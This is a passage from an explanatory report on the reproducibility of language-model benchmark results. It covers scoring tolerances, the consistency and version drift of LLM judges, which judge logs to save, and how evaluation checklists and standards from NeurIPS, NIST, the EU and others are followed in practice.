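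The other remedy is to report the result under every reasonable rule. *JevBench* (2026) tests 21 models on whether the probabilities they assign are consistent with one another. It saves the size of each inconsistency, so anyone can apply a new tolerance without querying the models again. The standard tolerance is a difference of 0.05 in probability. Between 0.03 and 0.1, no model moves more than four ranks and the leader stays the same. At 0.001, one model rises 14 ranks, and at 0.2 another rises 15. The broad ranking is therefore reliable only at moderate tolerances. Benchmarks with numerical answers can likewise save the relative error of each answer.

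Changing the tolerance can alter the gap between two models without changing their order. In *WirelessBench* (2026), a test of agents on wireless network problems, GPT-4o's score falls from 68.0% to 51.8% when the allowed error shrinks to 0.1%. The benchmark's reference agent, which checks its answers with tools, falls only from 84.6% to 79.1%, so the gap grows from 17 to 27 percentage points. *WirelessBench* argues that the strict score treats a slightly imprecise answer like one with the wrong unit, though only the second would be dangerous in a real network. Reporting both scores lets readers see how many of GPT-4o's errors are small.

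Evaluators still have to decide which rules are reasonable, and a biased evaluator could choose those to suit a model too. In their study of how settings affect rankings, Li and colleagues dealt with this by drawing their settings from published practice and fixing both the list of settings and the formula for the flip rate before looking at the results. They also disclosed what they decided afterwards, such as which comparisons to highlight. An evaluator taking the same approach to the chart benchmark would include the 5% and 2% tolerances, each with and without exact years, and publish all four scores.

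## What changes when the grader is itself a language model?

Evaluators often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade open-ended answers, because code that can check whether 240 is within 5% of 250 cannot assess how well a paragraph explains a chart. Rescoring then means running a language model again, so it has the same problems as a rerun, even though the answers are fixed.

### From an answer and a rubric to a score

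Suppose an item asks for a short description of the library's loans over the year. The rubric lists two criteria for a good answer: it must name the busiest month, and it must not invent a reason for the peak. The evaluation software puts these criteria into a prompt for the judge. In Inspect, the prompt template has slots for the question, the criterion, the answer and the grading instructions, according to UK AISI's *inspect ai.scorer*. The judge replies with a verdict and usually an explanation. The software then uses a text pattern to find the verdict and converts it into a score.

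Judge models give different kinds of verdict on different benchmarks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the judge checks one criterion at a time and returns a yes or no with a short justification. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard's software runs each comparison twice, once in each order, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

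A saved answer's score can change if the judge model returns a different verdict on the same input, if its provider updates or retires it, or if the evaluator revises the rubric.

### Asking the same judge again

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's saved answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with o3-mini's. Yorke used a dated snapshot of the judge at temperature zero and ran it three times on the same day. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But between two runs, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts.

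The score barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdicts on 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and those on 49 moved towards o3-mini. The model's rank among 28 models was less steady, at 11th, 7th and 11th, because several others were within about two points of it.

Some judges are much steadier than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on saved answers from ten models. The table gives the chance that two runs disagree about a comparison:

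| Judge | Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These rates are lower than Yorke's partly because Ayyagari showed the answers in only one order. Yorke's outcomes combine two verdicts, and a change in either can turn a tie into a win.

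With Gemini as the judge, 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons had the same result in all ten runs. On the rest, two runs gave different results about 40% of the time. The top three models were the same in every Gemini run, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, they differed between the two runs in at least half of all pairs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

Sampling at a higher temperature makes a judge's verdicts vary more. In a small test with 29 tasks and two OpenAI judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that 13.6% of verdicts at temperature 1 differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9% for the two judges.

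### Correcting agreement for chance

A judge that passes nearly every answer will agree with itself most of the time even if its few failing verdicts are random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance alone. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers twice:

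| | Second run: pass | Second run: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First run: pass** | 80 | 6 |
| **First run: fail** | 6 | 8 |

The runs agree on 88 answers. Each run passes 86% of them, so two unrelated runs with the same pass rate would agree by chance on $0.86^2 + 0.14^2$, or about 76%. Kappa is therefore $(0.88 - 0.76)/(1 - 0.76)$, or about 0.50. If each run had passed only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

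Yagubyan's two judges picked the same winner on 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51. For three or more runs, researchers can use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports alphas of only 0.27 to 0.56 for three open models that each judged MT-Bench answers three times. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in 61.3% of cases.

A kappa and a percentage are comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 83.2% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.45. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But correcting 83.2% for that much chance agreement would still give a kappa of 0.75. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out the comparisons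 that the experts called ties.

### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for repeatability, and Qwen 3 8B came first with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias. When it judged each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items whose answers are objectively right or wrong, its errors were highly repeatable, and its kappa with the correct labels was 0.29, the third lowest of 21 judges.

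Averaging several verdicts makes a score steadier but doesn't correct a bias they all share. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges graded 2,377 student essays several times each. Averaging a judge's scores did not make them as accurate as those of a second trained human. On the Portuguese essays, graded on a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, although all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Evaluators therefore need to compare a judge's scores with human scores as well as with its own repeated scores.

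### When the provider updates or retires the judge

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and average scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. The original judge for AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available either, so anyone who regrades old answers to these benchmarks has to use another judge. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026.

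Changing the judge can change many individual outcomes while barely moving the overall score. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed. That is about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again three months later. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge changed slightly fewer outcomes, 35.0%, but lowered the score by 4 points.

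Changing the judge can also change the rankings. In Ayyagari's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which may mean it favours its own answers. However, a token limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated those differently.

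Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on the same research proposals, 220 for two of the upgrades and 300 for Mistral's:

| Upgrade | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
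| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, so sampling accounts for some of the turnover. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of its top 30%. Its explanations were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few of them would not have noticed the problem.

A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or versions of a judge. Only two showed a statistically robust gain, both from replacing a very small Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, with a 4-billion-parameter one.

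### When the evaluator revises the rubric

Yorke also changed the instructions while keeping GPT-4.1 as the judge. Telling it to put accuracy first lowered the score by only 0.5 points but changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would change. In another version, Yorke asked for the verdict without any reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The score fell by 4.1 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This version was more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs, but the study has no human verdicts to check the extra ties against.

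Even rewording a rubric can affect the grading. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay rubrics, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Any edit to the rubric therefore needs a new version number and new verdicts for every model in the comparison. It is better to change the judge separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which change moved the scores.

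### What to save from the judge

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the judge's logs as well as the tested model's. For each verdict, the evaluator should save:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Judge version, host and settings | Another version may be harsher or more lenient |
| Full judge prompt, as sent | Small changes in wording can change verdicts |
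| Rubric version | Scores under different rubrics are not comparable |
| Order of the answers | It shows whether the judge favours a position |
| Raw verdict and explanation | A new parser can read them without calling the judge |
| Parsed score, and whether parsing succeeded | An unreadable verdict can otherwise look like a real one |

If several judges vote on an answer, the evaluator needs a record of each vote. Inspect saves the votes with the score, according to UK AISI's *model graded*. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a release of judge logs that also includes the call dates and the rules for retrying failed requests.

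If the judge's raw verdicts are saved, an evaluator can apply a new parser or scoring rule with ordinary code, and the result is exactly repeatable. Yorke did this by counting the narrowest wins as ties, which lowered the share of outcomes that changed between runs from 21.2% to 19.3% without any new calls to the judge. A new rubric or judge requires new verdicts, which may differ next time. In Inspect, the same function reruns the code if the grader is code, but sends new requests if the grader is a model. An example from UK AISI uses this function to grade one saved log with four different judges.

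Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their software counted an unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for answer A. It also did not save the raw responses, so they could not re-parse some of their results and cannot tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from correcting these false votes.

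In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable because long replies hit the token limit before reaching the verdict. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves an answer unscored if it cannot read the judge's verdict. Marking the answer wrong would penalize the tested model for the judge's failure.

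### An archived judge or a stronger hosted one

An evaluator who archives an open-weight judge can still use it after hosted judges are no longer available. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) uses only open judges, both for this reason and because its scoring method needs the probabilities of all ten digits, and hosted models provide only some of them. Archiving the weights does not guarantee identical verdicts, so the judge's inference needs the same controls as any other model's.

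How much accuracy is lost this way depends on the task. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.88 for the hosted Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.72 for the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and 0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B. The gap can disappear when the task is to predict which answer people prefer. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with users' votes on 100 English prompts. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the hosted Gemini 3.1 Flash both had a kappa of 0.17, and Gemma cost about half as much. Such votes are hard to predict, and the researchers themselves reached only about 0.2 when they labelled 200 comparisons by hand. They did not test the strongest hosted models.

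An archived judge is the better choice for scores that need to stay comparable over several years, if it agrees well enough with people on that task. Otherwise, the evaluator should use the stronger judge and plan for its replacement.

### How to replace a judge

The evaluator should keep a fixed set of human-graded answers and have the judge grade it again at regular intervals. The answers and human grades never change, so a shift in the judge's grades beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the judge or its prompt. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this method in simulated monitoring runs where the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash without notice. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the tested system.

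The set can be small if the shift is large. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change needed about 100.

When an evaluator plans to replace the judge, both the old and new judges should grade the human-graded set and the same saved answers from every model while the old judge is still available. The evaluator can then report the old and new results together, along with each judge's agreement with the human grades. Each judge should grade the answers at least twice, because some verdicts can change even when the judge stays the same.

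Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to decide how to handle a new judge. If the new judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently from the old judge, the evaluator should regrade the old answers. If only the average score has changed, a formula can convert the old scores. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-graded essays were enough to correct most of such a shift. In one case, the correction reduced an apparent fall of 133 points to 0.1.

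Scores from two judges should never appear in the same ranking. Ayyagari's average score for the same MT-Bench answers was 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an evaluator switched from Gemini to Sonnet and regraded none of the older models, new models would score about two points lower than equally good older ones. The new judge therefore has to grade the saved answers of every model in the ranking. Models without saved answers can appear only in the old ranking.

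## What do checklists and standards ask for, and are they followed?

Conferences, government institutes and the European Union have published lists of what an evaluation should document. Most of these lists are advice, but a few have consequences for authors or companies that ignore them.

### Conditions of publication, advice and legal duties

In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to complete Joelle Pineau's Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist. Its successor, the NeurIPS paper checklist of 2021, also covers ethics and the effects of research on society. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why, so a paper can still appear without public code.

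NIST's guidance is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST announcement dated 30 January 2026, presents a draft called AI 800-2 and invites comments until 31 March. NIST may have renumbered any final version, so it helps to search by title as well as by number. The draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) came out in November as SP 2400-801, which belongs to a different series.

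The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft in its voluntary guidance for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced this guidance, the group's first best practice document, on 23 July. Members have also written posts on particular questions, including *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry.

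The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary too, but tied to legal duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe it as a way to comply with some of the obligations in the EU's AI Act. Companies can also show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and that enforcement could begin a year later. The Commission can then request information, order a recall or demand access to a model, which could let it rerun tests that outsiders cannot.

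The Network points out that Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result doesn't come from flaws in the test, and external validity means it holds in real use. Companies that follow the code therefore meet a legal obligation partly by showing that their evaluations are reproducible.

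### What each list covers

| | ML Reproducibility Checklist (2020 version) | NeurIPS paper checklist | Network guidance (2026) | ISED's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | All hyperparameters used | The test details needed to understand the results | Temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning effort, with reasons | Temperature, other settings and prompts |
| Model version | The trained model, if the authors share code | Version of any existing model used | Version, provider and known details of how the provider runs it | Version |
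| Code | Evaluation code, dependencies and exact commands | Code and instructions, or a reason for withholding them | Commit hash | Code or formula for the score |
| Data version | Download link and data splits | Version of any existing dataset used | Version number of the evaluation | Contents and creation date |
| Raw outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Full logs of inputs and outputs | Not mentioned |
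| Judge logs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Full logs | The judge's version and prompt, but not its logs |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, average and variation | Error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests | Standard errors or intervals, and several trials per item | Confidence intervals |

Pineau's checklist was written when most papers described a model the researchers had trained themselves. A reader with the training code, the data and the trained model could regenerate the outputs. Someone testing a hosted model has none of these, so saved outputs are far more important.

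Of the four lists, only the Network's guidance covers raw outputs. It recommends that evaluators retain them, which is less demanding than publishing them and possible even for a laboratory that keeps its test questions secret. The NIST draft also covers publication. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes releasing transcripts as one of the draft's "emerging" practices, and quotes advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

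None of the four calls for checksums of datasets or outputs. The closest is the Network's commit hash, which covers only the evaluation code. An evaluator could follow all four and still be unable to show that an archived file of answers is the original.

The Network also recommends semantic versioning, with a new patch number for each bug fix. But fixing a bug can change scores considerably, as Hugging Face's new mathematics grader did. In Terminal-Bench, a patch leaves old scores valid, so someone used to that convention could be misled. An evaluator who labels a fix that changes scores as a patch should also state that the old outputs need rescoring.

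Evaluators usually run a benchmark several times while they look for mistakes, and the Network also advises them to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without these labels, a later reader may rescore the wrong file. The labels also make it harder to present the luckiest of several runs as the only one.

### Fixed settings or the best settings?

The Network says that evaluators comparing models should always grade the answers by the same rules, but that whether to give the models the same prompt and settings depends on the purpose. A shared prompt that suits one model and confuses another is a poor test of what each can do at its best.

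Appendix 3.2 of the EU code requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This means adjusting prompts, tools, computing time or even the model's training so that a test does not underestimate the model's abilities. Companies should match the elicitation that a person misusing the model could achieve.

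Elicitation makes a rerun harder because the final settings may come from dozens of trials. The Network recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can trace the process. It also warns against tuning the settings on the same items that produce the published score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test.

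This protects against settings that suit only the test questions, but it makes scores less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, 20% of the 198 questions is about 40. With the average $p_i(1-p_i)$ of 0.10 from the earlier examples, the standard deviation of a single run rises from 2.2 percentage points to 5. The Network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. Anyone who repeats the test needs to know which items were in the final set, since a score on all 198 would measure something else.

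Researchers and standards bodies also disagree about how often to repeat each item. The Princeton University researchers object that the NIST draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because two agents can both succeed 70% of the time but fail differently. One might always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails different tasks each time. In their own study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the researchers ran each task five times.

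The argument is strongest for agents that act without supervision. On a large benchmark of short questions, the main reason to repeat runs is to learn whether failures are predictable, which also requires separate results for each one.

The institutions broadly agree that scores need error estimates. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers might be no better. Even when the intervals overlap, an item-by-item comparison may still show a difference between the two models. A related NIST report uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, often gives more precise estimates of the uncertainty.

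### What do published results leave out?

*BetterBench* (2024), led by Anka Reuel of Stanford University, rated 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for good practice. It found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited published scores. They combined records from the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of models and benchmarks, then used software to check which details were present. The audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

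Each entry in the audit covers one model, one benchmark and one specific metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH becomes an entry for its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Of the 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the fields that Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum for repeating a test.

That minimum is very low. For an ordinary benchmark, it is the temperature and the token limit. For an agent benchmark, it also includes the test software, an evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's run.

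| Field | Entries it applies to | Share of those entries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | All | 95.6% |
| Temperature | All | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan | Agent benchmarks | 100% |
| Limits on the run | Agent benchmarks | 100% |

In the audit, 1,763 entries met the minimum, none of them agent results. Even these may be impossible to repeat, because the minimum doesn't require a record of the prompt, the seed, the hardware or any measures taken to make inference deterministic.

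A blank field is less serious when the setting does not apply. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature, so there is no value to report. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the listed answers generates no text, so it needs neither field. An entry such as "not applicable" is better than a blank in these cases, because readers cannot tell whether a blank field does not apply or was forgotten.

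Reuel and colleagues also checked each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields, including its purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the collection that supplies many of these fields, so part of the low figure probably reflects gaps in the collection rather than in what the benchmarks' creators published.

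Every benchmark had a score, but none had a link to a preregistration, which is a plan the evaluator files before the test. The Network describes preregistration as best practice. None had an entry for whether the benchmark is still maintained, which is unsurprising because Evaluation Cards introduced this field and relies on volunteers to fill it in.

### Missing details and failed reruns

Reuel and colleagues got the 96.5% figure by counting details that were missing from the records. They did not rerun any of the tests, so the figure doesn't show how often a repeated test would give a result that differs by more than the stated error.

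A detail can be missing from the database even though the evaluator published it. If a leaderboard's temperature is given only on its methods page and the software collects only the table of scores, every entry from that leaderboard will lack a temperature, although a reader could find it quickly. A rerun can also fail even with complete settings, as when HELM's saved seed selected different items after a software update.

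The missing fields still matter, because anyone repeating a test without knowing the token limit has to guess it. A wrong guess can ruin the score, as it would have for Qwen3-8B. If the new score then differs from the original, it is often impossible to tell whether the original score or the guess was wrong.

### Do developers report less than outsiders?

For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the audit had results from both the model's developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the minimum fields on average, and the developers' records contained none.

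The gap could come partly from where the two groups publish. Developers often announce scores in blog posts or long PDF reports, and software may extract the number but miss the settings in a footnote. Outside evaluators are more likely to use a framework that writes a log. The gap can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document, because the comparison uses the same models and benchmarks for both groups. Whatever the cause, anyone working from the database would have no settings for the developers' scores and few for the outside evaluators' scores.

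For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so most scores can't be compared with a second source. The share reported only by developers was 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Outside checks are therefore least common for agent benchmarks, which are also the hardest to repeat and the ones where no record met the minimum.

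### When organizations report different scores

Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when scores differed by more than 5%. Scores differed by this much in 7.2% of the few combinations that several parties had reported. In a narrower comparison of cases where different organizations reported the same metric, the share was 51.9% (94 of 181). The second figure is more informative for comparing published scores, though 181 cases are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the record.

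The threshold is the same for every benchmark, regardless of how much scores vary by chance. In the earlier example of a 30-item benchmark, two single runs with the same settings would differ by more than 5 percentage points a little over half the time. On ChartQA, which has 2,500 questions, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Without the number of items and runs behind each score, readers can't tell how much of the 51.9% is real disagreement and how much is ordinary variation.

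Different settings probably explain many of the larger gaps. The Evaluation Cards website lists recorded differences in settings, such as the temperature or the number of examples in the prompt, next to the scores. But it can list only what the records contain, and most records contain neither of the two minimum settings.

The software also has to match different names for the same model. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, it matches "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to one identifier. This keeps one model's results together, but "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot, while "gpt-4" is an alias that has pointed to different versions. Some apparent disagreements between results may therefore be between two versions of a model.

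### Did checklists make research more reproducible?

The best-known evidence comes from NeurIPS, the conference that introduced the first checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly 75% of the papers accepted there in 2019 came with code, up from less than half the year before. About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them assess a paper.

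The rise in code sharing can't be credited to the checklist alone, because in the same year NeurIPS introduced a policy that encouraged authors to submit code. The rise also doesn't show whether anyone got the same results with that code.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited studies and succeeded at least partly with half of them. They succeeded with 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. When code was available, how carefully it was documented made no apparent difference.

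Together, the two studies make it plausible that a checklist improves reproducibility if it leads authors to release files. Neither shows this directly, since Gundersen and colleagues did not compare papers written with and without a checklist, and researchers who share code may also work more carefully. Gundersen and colleagues also used a small sample that did not consist of language model benchmarks. Reruns of those benchmarks can fail because the model is no longer available.

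### Ticking boxes

Critics of checklists say that people learn to give the right answers without changing what they do. ISED warns that overly rigid standards may encourage gaming. For example, an evaluator who writes "temperature: 0" for a model that ignores the setting has met the requirement but misled the reader.

Evaluation Cards is open to the same criticism. Its completeness score measures whether each field has an entry, not whether the evaluation was good. To reduce the temptation to fill in fields just to raise the score, Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks and only display what is missing. This also removes most of the pressure to comply, because a developer who leaves every field blank risks only the disapproval of readers who notice.

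Requiring researchers to supply files makes it harder for them to claim something they haven't done than asking them to tick a box. Anyone can tick "yes" next to "We saved the raw outputs", but with a file of 2,500 replies, a reader can count the rows, look at the recorded settings and rescore a sample. Researchers may tick a box wrongly because they are in a hurry, but they would have to commit deliberate fraud to fabricate the file.

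### The burden on small teams

Filling in forms also takes time, and small teams have less of it. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists are tiring to complete and make evaluators repeat work they have already done for a model's documentation, and that this is why evaluators have not widely adopted them. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, but leaves open which of its recommendations they should put first and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation can count as good practice.

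ISED's answer is to match the documentation required to the risk, so a small test of a customer-service chatbot would need less than a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. ISED also expects wider use of report templates, provided they stay flexible. NIST is developing templates for AI documentation in general in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a July draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Templates save teams the work of designing their own forms, but not the work of filling them in.

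Software can do much of that work. Evaluation frameworks already write logs, and the Every Eval Ever converters can turn these into shared records, so a team that keeps its logs can produce most of a record without filling in a form. For benchmark descriptions, Evaluation Cards uses Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that has a language model gather details from papers and online repositories and then checks them for factual consistency.

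Automation is a good reply to the complaint about burden, but it has limits. A framework records the settings it sent, which may differ from those the provider applied. People still have to report why the evaluator chose a benchmark, how many prompts the team tried before the final run and whether the developer paid for the test.

Automatic records also help only if evaluators release them. The converters already feed the database behind the audit, but more than nine in ten of its entries still did not include the temperature setting. Many of its results come from leaderboards, and the evaluators may have logs that include the temperature but have not released them.
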